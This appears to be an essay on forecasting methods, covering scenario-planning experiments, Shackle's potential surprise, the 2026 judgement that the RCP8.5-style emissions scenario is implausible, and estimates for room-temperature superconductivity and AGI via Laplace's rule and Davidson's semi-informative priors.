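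The exercises also led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. LeCompte describes the evidence that accuracy suffered as limited, and it covers only two subjects. Canada stayed together, but in 1995 Quebec's voters came within about one percentage point of choosing sovereignty, and a single event can greatly change an accuracy score. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored their 25-year forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead grew, and when they assumed a nuclear war, it disappeared. The probability totals above 100 per cent are better evidence of a problem, since they would have been wrong whatever happened to Canada.

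People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Tetlock found that working through scenarios of how things could have turned out, starting from the conditions at the time, helped experts remember their forecasts more accurately, though still not perfectly.

### Experiments that found benefits

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, review three earlier experiments, all on students. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to estimate quantities such as market share and to give a range around each estimate. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, meaning they had become less confident. In 1996, however, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that psychology students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group in their fifty-year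 forecasts of matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the wording of a problem changes. Their students also thought their decisions had improved, but this is weak evidence that they had.

Schoemaker's result is compatible with Tetlock's, since in both, people who imagined more outcomes took more of them seriously. This probably helps people state a range, because most people's ranges are too narrow. It causes trouble when they have to divide 100 per cent between outcomes, because raising one outcome's share means lowering another's. However, Schoemaker had no control group, so something other than the scenarios may have widened the ranges.

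Phadnis and colleagues studied experienced planners and transport executives instead of students. In three workshops, these experts assessed real investments in American freight infrastructure over a 30-year horizon. Each expert answered a questionnaire, read one scenario, discussed it for a morning with others who had the same one, and answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon, the experts saw the other groups' scenarios and conclusions, then answered the questionnaire a third time.

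At a workshop for an ocean port, 70 per cent of the experts' judgements changed between the first questionnaire and the last, but their average confidence stayed almost the same, at 0.811 before and 0.814 after. On this scale, 0.5 meant an even chance that their advice was right and 1 meant certainty.

When experts changed their judgement of an investment after the morning session, the direction of the change depended on their scenario. If the investment suited their scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were towards a more favourable view, compared with 47 per cent of all changes. If it was a waste in their scenario, 69 per cent were towards a less favourable view, compared with 53 per cent of all changes. The researchers had assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of employer, so an expert's scenario was no evidence about which future would arrive, yet it influenced their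 advice about the next 30 years. The finding is partly circular, because the groups themselves had voted on which investments suited their scenario shortly before answering the questionnaire.

The clearest benefit came from seeing several scenarios. At a workshop for a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. After the experts saw the scenarios, the share of choices for specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the share for the two most flexible strategies rose from 20 to 34 per cent. Preferring flexibility makes sense after being reminded that several futures could happen, and it doesn't require deciding how likely each one is. These workshops had no control group either, and it will take decades to find out whether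 the advice was good.

Training that combines scenarios with probabilities has a better record. *Better forecasting* reports on a forecasting project whose participants received less than an hour's training a year, either in probabilistic reasoning or in developing scenarios. It describes the training as a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their decisions. The scenario course taught participants to consider best and worst cases and to check that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 per cent, the check that Tetlock's experts failed.

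### Potential surprise

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a way to grade possible futures in which the grades, unlike probabilities, need not add up to one. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949) and later books, he suggested asking how surprised a person would be, given what they know now, if an outcome happened. He called this the outcome's potential surprise, which runs from zero, when the person sees no obstacle to the outcome, up to a maximum, when they consider it impossible. Shackle thought that probabilities suited dice and insurance, where the same kind of event happens many times, but not a decision such as building a factory, which nobody can repeat under the same conditions.

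Potential surprise, written s below, follows different rules from probability:

- In a complete list of outcomes, at least one has zero surprise, because something has to happen.
- "A or B" is as surprising as the less surprising of the two: s(A or B) = min(s(A), s(B)).
- "A and B" is at least as surprising as the more surprising of the two: s(A and B) ≥ max(s(A), s(B)).

The table shows both methods applied to the question of how most passengers will cross the Atlantic in 2200. The figures are invented, and the surprise scale runs from 0 to 10.

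| Outcome | Probability | Potential surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft burning synthetic fuel | 35% | 0 |
| Hydrogen aircraft | 25% | 0 |
| Something not on this list | 20% | 0 |
| Ships | 12% | 3 |
| Tube trains | 8% | 5 |
| Synthetic-fuel or hydrogen aircraft | 60% | 0 |
| Ships or tube trains | 20% | 3 |
| Tube trains, after a ban on flying | 2% | 5 or more |

The first five rows cover every outcome, so their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. To raise the chance of tube trains, the planner has to lower another probability. The surprise values do not have to add up to a fixed total. Three rival outcomes have zero surprise, and the planner could add a fourth without changing the others. Scenario planners use "plausible" in much the same way, since calling one scenario plausible does not make its rivals less plausible.

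Shackle's method is also better at expressing ignorance. A planner who knows nothing about synthetic fuel can assign zero potential surprise to both its success and its failure. Using probabilities, the planner might assign 50 per cent to each, but dividing success into two kinds and giving all three outcomes equal probabilities would raise the chance of success to 67 per cent. The same division would leave the potential surprise of success at zero.

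Potential surprise doesn't accumulate. Suppose a planner lists 100 independent wild cards, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening by 2050 and a surprise rating of 8. Under Shackle's rule, the rating for at least one of them happening is also 8, but the probability is 63 per cent. A planner who used only the surprise ratings would have no reason to prepare for wild cards in general, although at least one will probably happen.

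People's feelings of surprise don't follow Shackle's rules either. Tversky and Kahneman note that people find it more surprising to hear that a tennis champion lost the first set than that she lost the first set but won the match. The second statement includes the first, so by the rule for "A and B" it should be at least as surprising. A good explanation therefore reduces felt surprise just as it raises estimates of probability. Shackle's scale works only if people apply the rules deliberately, and those who do could avoid the conjunction fallacy with probabilities as well.

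### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Scenario planners disagree about whether to publish probabilities with their scenarios. The argument became prominent in 2001, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them were. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, argued in *Nature* that policymakers need to know how likely the dangerous outcomes are, and that if experts did not tell them, people who knew less would supply their own estimates. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices rather than testable laws of nature, so any probabilities would be opinions that looked like measurements.

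Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, give practical reasons for not assigning probabilities to scenarios. A handful of scenarios seldom covers every outcome, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent. If a scenario gives an electricity price for every year to 2050, the chance of exactly those prices is practically zero, so a probability for that scenario means little. The elements of a scenario also depend on each other in ways that are hard to calculate. And when a scenario's readers can influence the outcome, as governments can with emissions, the probabilities depend on their decisions.

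Supporters of probabilities can answer most of these objections by changing what the probabilities refer to. A planner can put a probability on a range, such as an average price above £100 per megawatt-hour in 2050, and use the scenario as one illustration of it. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest adding a "something else" category for outcomes that nobody described. If readers control part of the outcome, experts can give a separate probability for each policy, such as one with a carbon tax and one without.

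The objection that the probabilities are invented is harder to answer. Critics can add that a figure from an official body carries more authority than a reader's own guess, which the reader at least knows is a guess. The usual reply, which weakens as the forecast horizon grows, is that a probability can be an honest statement of belief without being a measurement, and that others can score it later.

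But scenarios published without probabilities still involve judgements of likelihood. In 2014 a manager at National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity network, explained that the company gave its energy scenarios no probabilities and liked to believe that all were equally plausible. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that this encourages readers to treat them all as equally likely. Planners also judge likelihood when they choose which scenarios to publish, because they leave out those they consider too improbable.

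National Grid also chose between options using a method called least worst regret, which it said did not depend on probabilities. Regret is how much more a decision costs than the best decision for the scenario that occurs. The planner works out each option's regret in every scenario and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In this invented example, a planner chooses the size of a power station.

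| Option | Cost if demand is low | Cost if demand is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small power station | £10 billion | £30 billion | £12 billion |
| Large power station | £18 billion | £18 billion | £8 billion |

Least worst regret leads to the large station. If p is the chance of high demand, the small station has an expected cost of 10 + 20p billion pounds, which exceeds the large station's 18 billion only when p is above 40 per cent. A planner who wants the lowest average cost would choose the large station only above that threshold, whereas least worst regret selects it even when p is 1 per cent. If the planner drops the high-demand scenario as too unlikely, the method selects the small station instead. Wheatcroft and colleagues consider the case for the method weak, partly because the result depends on which scenarios the planner includes. The method can be a reasonable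 choice for someone who cares more about avoiding a very costly mistake than about the average cost, but the planner still has to judge which scenarios are likely enough to include.

Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest ranking scenarios by plausibility, a simple compromise that requires less than a full set of probabilities. But a detailed scenario can easily rank above a vaguer one that includes it, which is the same error that Linda's description produced. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose using scenarios to describe plausible futures and probabilities to judge how likely those futures are.

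Tetlock's Canadian exercise suggests that experts should divide 100 per cent between broad outcomes before they hear any stories, so that each story gets a share of one outcome's total. If they give Canada's breakup a 20 per cent chance, they have to divide that 20 per cent among the stories about Quebec, the Maritimes and Alberta. An expert who finds the stories persuasive may still raise the total, but has to say which other outcome became less likely and why.

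## How the highest climate emissions scenario came to be judged implausible

RCP8.5 was the highest emissions scenario that climate models used in the early 2010s. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers treated it as the expected future. Stephen Schneider had warned that people would attach their own probabilities to emissions scenarios published without them. In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for climate models judged the emissions in RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, implausible.

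### What the scenario assumed

Around 2010, researchers agreed on four representative concentration pathways (RCPs) so that every climate model could simulate the same futures. The number in each name is the radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy that human activity adds to the Earth's heat balance. A forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre is about 3.6 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

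In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) reached a radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 by assuming a large population, slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy. In their scenario, coal use rises about fivefold by 2100, carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple, and factories turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short.

SSP5-8.5 reached the same forcing through a very different society. SSP5 is one of five "shared socioeconomic pathways", which are storylines about population, wealth and technology. In *Fossil-fueled development (SSP5)* (Kriegler, Bauer and colleagues, 2017), the economy grows fast, the population peaks and declines, and people travel widely and eat a lot of meat. Fossil fuels are abundant, renewable energy improves slowly, and energy demand as much as triples. In both scenarios, fossil fuel use grows for a century and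 no government tries to limit it.

Both were baselines, meaning scenarios without climate policy, and both were near the top of the published range. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, put RCP8.5 at around the 90th percentile of the baselines available when its designers chose it. Modellers pick assumptions to explore and do not sample futures at random, so this percentile doesn't imply a 10 per cent chance of RCP8.5 being exceeded. Some baselines had emissions no higher than those in RCP4.5, the second lowest of the four pathways.

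### How a high baseline became "business as usual"

In 2011, a no-policy baseline looked like a continuation of the trends of the time, though the two are different. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) write in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* that global emissions had grown by 30 per cent in a decade and coal use by nearly 50 per cent, while clean energy was still expensive in most countries.

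The paper that introduced RCP8.5 also left room for this confusion by describing the scenario as "a relatively conservative business as usual case" (quoted in Kummer 2015, on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog). "Conservative" seems to have meant cautious about income and technical progress, but readers could easily take it to mean that emissions might well be higher.

Having only four pathways made matters worse. RCP8.5 was the only baseline among them, so climate scientists who wanted to simulate a world without climate policy had no alternative. Hausfather and colleagues blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

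The label "business as usual" also had two meanings. *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), a brief from the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium in Canada, uses it to mean current policies with no significant further action. Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, two senior American scientists, used the older meaning, a world with no climate policies, when they wrote in 2021 that the label "remains 100% accurate" (quoted in Pielke, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, 2026). By then many governments had climate policies, so continuing as before no longer meant a world without them. Even under the older meaning, RCP8.5 was only one of many possible no-policy worlds, and its emissions were unusually high.

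Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to see climate scientists drop the term "business as usual" but did not think the change very substantive. The change matters a good deal for estimates of what climate policy achieves, because they depend on the baseline. Policies that limit warming to 1.8°C appear to avoid 2.9°C of warming compared with SSP5-8.5, which reaches 4.7°C in 2100, but only 1.7°C compared with the average baseline, which reaches about 3.5°C.

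### The dispute before 2026

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, disputed how long-range energy models estimated future coal production. The models had based their estimates on the total amount of coal in the ground, assuming that people would learn to extract ever more of it cheaply. When oil and gas became scarce in these models, coal replaced them. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that this approach had distorted energy projections since the 1970s. They called scenarios with vast future coal use "exceptionally unlikely" and recommended that researchers stop prioritizing SSP5-8.5 and that policy studies stop using it as a benchmark.

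In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that high-emissions outcomes were becoming less plausible every year because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had stopped growing. Their argument depends on recent events, whereas Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's would have applied equally in 2011. Hausfather and Peters also asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

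Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that August. They pointed out that its total emissions for 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of actual emissions. Warming depends mainly on total emissions, so they considered RCP8.5 the best guide to climate risk until the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters disputed this in a letter to the same journal, *RCP8.5 is a problematic scenario for near-term emissions* (2020).

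The match was real, but it was weak evidence about the rest of the century. People now emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, so fifteen years of emissions add up to at most 600 billion tonnes, roughly 7 per cent of what SSP5-8.5 would release between 2005 and 2100. Several scenarios fit the early years almost equally well, just as a straight line and an exponential both fit sixty years of energy data. The totals also included emissions from clearing land, which researchers know much less precisely than those from burning fuel. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions have followed RCP4.5 more closely over the past decade.

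Schwalm's team argued more convincingly for studying RCP8.5 than for expecting it. A planner designing a sea wall wants to know what high warming would do, even if it is unlikely. Warming could also release more carbon dioxide and methane from soils and permafrost than models assumed, so high forcing might result from lower human emissions than those in RCP8.5.

### The 2026 decision

The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project, or ScenarioMIP, chooses the emissions scenarios that climate modelling centres simulate. It began work on a new set in June 2023 and sent drafts out for two rounds of review. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judged the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions.

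Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", without setting a numerical threshold. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and accept that the future may lie outside their range of scenarios. Their test is stricter than that of Voros's cone. By Voros's definition, SSP5-8.5 is still plausible, though very improbable, because nothing known about nature or society prevents governments from banning wind farms and subsidising coal for 75 years. It would be implausible only if Ritchie and Dowlatabadi are right that there is not enough coal to burn. ScenarioMIP has a practical reason for the stricter test, because modelling centres can run only a few scenarios.

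| New scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| High | Governments abandon climate policies, countries turn inward, and clean energy stops getting cheaper as fast |
| High-to-Low | Emissions follow roughly the High path until mid-century, then fall to net zero by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies in force in 2025 continue, with no new ones |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger action comes late, and carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around 2100 |
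| Low | Carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around 2070, and warming probably stays below 2°C |
| Very Low | Emissions fall as fast as the team considers plausible |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming overshoots 1.5°C by more than in Very Low, then falls as machines and plants remove carbon dioxide from the air |

None of the seven scenarios is a no-policy baseline. According to RealClimate (2026), the blog on which Schmidt writes, such baselines made sense when governments had done little, but "business" is no longer "usual". Even High departs from present trends. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not a business-as-usual scenario, and they do not call Medium the most likely one.

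Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so differences in warming come only from the emissions.

| Scenario | Set | Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | Old | 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 | Old | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High | New | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
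| Very Low | New | 310 | 1.6°C |
| SSP1-1.9 | Old | 110 | 1.5°C |

Yearly emissions in 2100 are 55 billion tonnes in High, compared with 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. The highest scenario in each of the previous three generations produced between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming, so this is the first time the top of the range has dropped.

The lowest scenarios changed too. The old ones had emissions falling quickly from 2020, which did not happen, and ScenarioMIP no longer considers it plausible to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. In the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C and then declines.

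### An implausible path and an implausible temperature

Warming could still reach 4°C even if emissions never reach 126 billion tonnes a year. Scientists are unsure how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and how much of it the oceans and forests will keep absorbing, so each emissions path could lead to a range of temperatures. Hausfather gives a 5 to 95 per cent range of 2.6 to 4.4°C for the High scenario in 2100. A lognormal curve fitted to the upper part of that range gives about a 13 per cent chance of passing 4°C. Hausfather calculates about a 3 per cent chance for the Medium scenario, which has a central estimate of 2.9°C.

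Suppose, for illustration, that a planner gives a 50 per cent chance to emissions like those in Medium, a 10 per cent chance to emissions like those in High, and the rest to lower paths that never reach 4°C. The total chance of 4°C by 2100 is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 13, or 2.8 per cent, of which Medium contributes 1.5 percentage points. On these assumptions, 4°C is slightly more likely to result from ordinary emissions and an unexpectedly sensitive climate than from a return to coal.

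In High, warming continues after 2100, and Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* projects that it will reach around 2150 the level that the old set's highest scenario reached in 2100. Hausfather puts the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 at about 60 per cent in High and 25 per cent in Medium. Earlier studies of a 4°C world therefore still describe a possible future, but those that presented 4°C by 2100 as the expected result need correcting.

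The new models may widen these ranges. Most will calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, whereas earlier models took the concentration as given. All the scenarios leave out the damage that warming does to economies and farming, because other researchers use the scenarios to estimate that damage. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements of plausibility depend on this omission, especially for the High scenario. If the world warmed by more than 3°C, crop failures and storms would presumably affect how much people could produce and burn.

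### Whether the new high scenario is plausible

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist who had criticised the use of RCP8.5 for years, welcomed its retirement. ScenarioMIP had aimed to make its replacement, High, "as high as plausible", but Pielke (2026) objects in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* that it released no formal analysis to show that it had succeeded. He accepts the coal assumption, which he calls extreme and unlikely but plausible. Coal use in High reaches 1.5 times its 2025 level by 2100 and supplies 27 per cent of the world's energy, about the same share as now.

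Pielke objects to the scenario's carbon intensity, the carbon released per unit of energy. Carbon intensity fell from 0.795 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year in 1900 to 0.554 in 1990 and 0.516 in 2024. Pielke fits a decline of 0.40 per cent a year to the whole period, which would bring it to 0.370 by 2100. In High, it falls at that rate until 2050 and then stops falling, ending the century at 0.471. Pielke considers this implausible on its face but says he would like to hear the justification. The argument goes back to Jesse Ausubel, who complained in 1995 that the "Business as Usual" scenario in the first IPCC report had reversed a decline in carbon intensity that had lasted more than a century.

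The objection depends on the period chosen, which weakens it. Between 1990 and 2024 carbon intensity fell by only about 0.2 per cent a year. At that rate it would reach about 0.44 in 2100, and High is only 7 per cent above that. A scenario in which governments abandon climate policy should also depart from the trend. Pielke's request for the analysis is better justified, since a storyline about nationalism and scarce minerals explains how High could happen but not how likely it is.

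The top of the range also moved during the work. According to Pielke's *The Retreat Continues* (2026), total fossil emissions to 2100 in the High scenario fell by about a fifth, from 4,349 billion tonnes in the April version to 3,438 billion in the final data. The April figures were placeholders, and van Vuuren's team had warned that they would change. Even so, a boundary that can shift this much within months is only approximate.

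### The claim that the IPCC admitted error

In a post on 16 May 2026 that named RCP8.5, US President Donald Trump said the United Nations' "top climate committee" had just admitted that its own projections were wrong. Four days later, the IPCC replied that news reports had wrongly attributed the paper to it. The IPCC does not produce or own scenarios, and ScenarioMIP belongs to a separate body, the World Climate Research Programme.

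RCP8.5 was a scenario with no probability attached, so the new paper was not an admission of a failed forecast either. People who presented RCP8.5 as the likely future did make a forecast, and it was a poor one. McSweeney and colleagues note that a White House order of May 2025 contained this narrower and largely fair criticism that presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome was misleading.

### Wrong from the start or overtaken by events

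RCP8.5 could have been plausible in 2010 even if it was never probable. Detlef van Vuuren, a member of the ScenarioMIP team, told McSweeney and colleagues that it had "never been a likely outcome". Chris Smith, another member, told them that it was not implausible in 2010 but that the world had since made it implausible by slowing the growth of emissions.

Michael Liebreich, an energy analyst, thinks RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario, was implausible before it was published. In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, he says it stopped being plausible in 2006, when China set a target of cutting energy use per unit of economic output by 20 per cent in five years. But emissions stayed close to RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, so its designers had some reason to think such growth could continue. Hausfather and colleagues doubt that a tripling of emissions by 2100 was ever particularly plausible, but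 think a doubling was.

An estimated 40 per cent of the apparent fall in projected warming reflects cheaper clean energy and new policies, and the rest comes from starting with an extreme case. Today's current-policy path is about 1.7°C below RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario, but only 0.7°C below the average baseline scenario, which reached about 3.5°C. The average of published scenarios is not a forecast, but the International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker gave similar estimates, of 3.5 and 3.6°C, before the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Because the baselines come from a database published in 2022, some of them already include cheaper clean energy, which would make 0.7°C an underestimate of the progress.

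Whether RCP8.5 was always implausible or became so depends on which objection was decisive. If there was never enough recoverable coal, it was already implausible in 2011, and its designers could in principle have known this. It became implausible only during the 2010s if cheap solar panels and climate policy ruled it out. ScenarioMIP relied on costs, policy and emissions trends, and did not treat coal supply as a limit. Its High scenario assumes burning considerably more fossil fuel than the world's known reserves, the deposits that companies can extract at today's prices with today's methods. Van Vuuren and colleagues allow this because total resources, which include undiscovered and currently uneconomic deposits, are larger still, and better technology or higher prices might make them worth extracting. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had criticised that kind of reasoning in 2017, though High needs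 far less coal than RCP8.5 did.

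## Possible futures: changes that depend on unknown discoveries

Possible futures depend on discoveries that nobody has made. Current knowledge doesn't rule them out, but nobody knows how to reach them. By contrast, climate modellers could judge their emissions scenarios from costs, policies and trends because people already know how to burn coal and build solar panels. Nobody can estimate the cost of a possible future or draw up a schedule for it, but a forecaster can still give it a probability by making some assumptions.

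### A superconductor for ordinary conditions

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, so a cable made from one could carry power across a continent with almost no loss. Each superconductor works only below its own critical temperature. Physicists have looked for one that works at room temperature, usually taken as 300 kelvin (K) or 27°C, and at ordinary air pressure. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) review the record temperatures and report a new one in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*.

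| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K (−269°C) | Ordinary |
| 1974 | Niobium and germanium | 23 K (−250°C) | Ordinary |
| 1987 | Copper oxide with yttrium | 93 K (−180°C) | Ordinary |
| 1993 | Copper oxide with mercury | 133 K (−140°C) | Ordinary |
| 1994 | The same copper oxide with mercury | 164 K (−109°C) | 300,000 atmospheres |
| 2019 | Lanthanum and hydrogen | 260 K (−13°C) | 1.9 million atmospheres |
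| 2026 | Copper oxide with mercury, after squeezing | 151 K (−122°C) | Ordinary |

Deng and colleagues set the 2026 record by squeezing the 1993 material, cooling it to 4.2 K and suddenly releasing the pressure, which preserved most of the increase in its critical temperature. But when they warmed one sample to room temperature, its critical temperature fell from 147 to 143 K, a serious drawback for a method meant to produce a material that works at room temperature.

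Extending the trend in superconducting temperatures does not help much. A straight line through the 1911 and 2026 records at ordinary pressure reaches 300 K in about 2143, while a line through the 1993 and 2026 records reaches it around 2300. Neither line reflects a steady cause of progress, since the biggest jump came when physicists turned to a new family of materials.

No known physical law rules out room-temperature superconductivity. *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature* (2024) uses the fundamental constants of physics to place the upper limit on superconducting temperature between 100 and 1,000 K. Semenok, Altshuler and Yuzbashyan concluded in *Fundamental limits on the electron-phonon coupling and superconducting Tc* (2024) that room-temperature superconductivity is feasible, but only in hydrogen compounds.

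Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*. They studied conventional superconductors, in which crystal vibrations bind electrons into pairs. The critical temperature is high when the vibrations are fast and affect the electrons strongly. A standard formula gives 260 K for a material with nearly the best value of each. But in calculations for more than 20,000 metals, the team found that fast vibrations usually affected the electrons only weakly. The two best candidates, hypothetical compounds of lithium and hydrogen with silver or gold, reached only about 109 and 116 K, and both would be unstable. The team called conventional superconductivity at room temperature and ordinary pressure "extremely unlikely", though not forbidden. The calculations do not cover unconventional superconductors such as the copper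 oxides, which already hold the record at ordinary pressure.

No one knows how to reach the goal, either. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (*机器学习筛选出两种新型超导材料，为寻找室温超导体提供新路径*) that scientists have found more than 7,000 superconductors, mostly by accident, and only about 20 by theoretical prediction. Heil, in *Paper published in PNAS*, calls prediction one of the field's two grand challenges.

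A superconductor that works at 300 K and ordinary pressure is classed as possible because nobody can name a material that would do this. Someone could argue that it is plausible and that only know-how is missing, since quantum mechanics governs the electrons in every solid. But Drexler could describe molecular machines and calculate how they would behave. If someone named a superconducting material and the calculations held up, the idea would move from possible to plausible.

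The estimates below are for a superconductor with a critical temperature of 300 K. *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists* (2026) explains that such a material would not be practical at 300 K, because a superconductor just below its critical temperature tolerates only small currents and weak magnetic fields. A material useful at that temperature would probably need a critical temperature of at least 400 K, which is a harder target.

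### Popper's argument against predicting history

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued that people cannot predict discoveries, and therefore cannot predict history. His target was historicism, his name for theories such as Marxism that claim to find laws of historical development. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his claim to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". The argument, from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), has five steps:

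1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has an impossible aim, and it collapses.

New knowledge clearly influences history over centuries, but how much varies with the subject. Specialists' 1988 and 1997 forecasts of which countries would become nuclear powers held up well over the next 25 years. The basic physics of the bomb was already decades old, so the forecasts depended mainly on what governments would decide.

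Popper argued that future knowledge is unpredictable because nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, that person has to describe a wheel, and so has already invented it.

The example shows that nobody can specify the content of a discovery in advance, but a forecaster may still be able to predict that one will happen. A forecaster can describe a room-temperature superconductor by what it does, without knowing what it is made of. Anyone who predicted in 1990 that solar panels would keep getting cheaper was relying on improvements that engineers had not yet invented, and the costs kept falling.

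Forecasters can estimate the likelihood only of discoveries that people can describe beforehand. Nobody in 1850 could have asked how likely a quantum computer was, because the idea depends on quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the 1920s. The further ahead forecasters look, the more the future depends on discoveries that nobody has thought of yet.

The conclusion that history is unpredictable is too broad if it covers every kind of forecast. Popper allowed predictions of what would happen under stated conditions, such as those an economist makes. Mises Wire, an economics website, mentions a related objection, that Marx described tendencies and did not make unconditional predictions. Popper's argument rules out a detailed and certain account of the year 2500, but it allows a forecaster to give a 30 per cent chance that someone will have made a room-temperature superconductor by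 then, provided the forecaster can explain how they arrived at that figure.

### Laplace's rule

One source for such a number is how long people have already tried and failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to use a record of this kind when nothing else is known. Suppose that success has the same chance p every year, and that p is unknown. Laplace began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each failure then makes high values less likely. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), so the chance of failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the next m years all fail is:

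(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The middle terms cancel. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of success within m years:

m/(n + m + 1)

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, 115 years ago. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt to find a room-temperature superconductor, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 100/216, or about 46 per cent, of finding one within the next century, and about 8 per cent within ten years.

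The estimate depends on the year chosen as the start of the search. Counting from 1957, when physicists published the theory that explains conventional superconductors, gives 59 per cent for the next century. Counting from 1987, when a superconductor first worked at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, gives 71 per cent. The later start gives a higher estimate because it leaves out years of failure. Both dates are defensible, and the rule doesn't specify which to use.

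The rule also starts out far too optimistic, giving a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, points out that it gives any project, however ambitious, a 91 per cent chance of success within ten years. The figure becomes 83 per cent if each attempt lasts two years and 99 per cent if each lasts a month, although the project is the same. For superconductors, the length of an attempt now matters little, because after 115 years, counting in months still gives 46 per cent, but the initial optimism still affects the estimate.

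### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the date when serious work began
- what counts as a trial, such as a year or a 1 per cent increase in all the research done so far
- the chance of success on the first trial, written 1/N
- the number of "virtual successes", v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate

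After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n/v). Davidson prefers a v of between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, the chance of success within m more trials is:

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. When v is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N means an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

Davidson designed the method to estimate when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. To choose N, he looked at comparable efforts. Eleven ambitious projects in science and technology had taken a median of 75 years, though he had picked only projects that succeeded. The research group AI Impacts had found that a notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000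 to 1/100 for a year of work, with 1/300 as his central value. Using several definitions of a trial, he estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent.

He meant this as a starting point and deliberately left out what AI systems could already do. AI has improved greatly since 2021, so 8 per cent is no longer a reasonable overall estimate.

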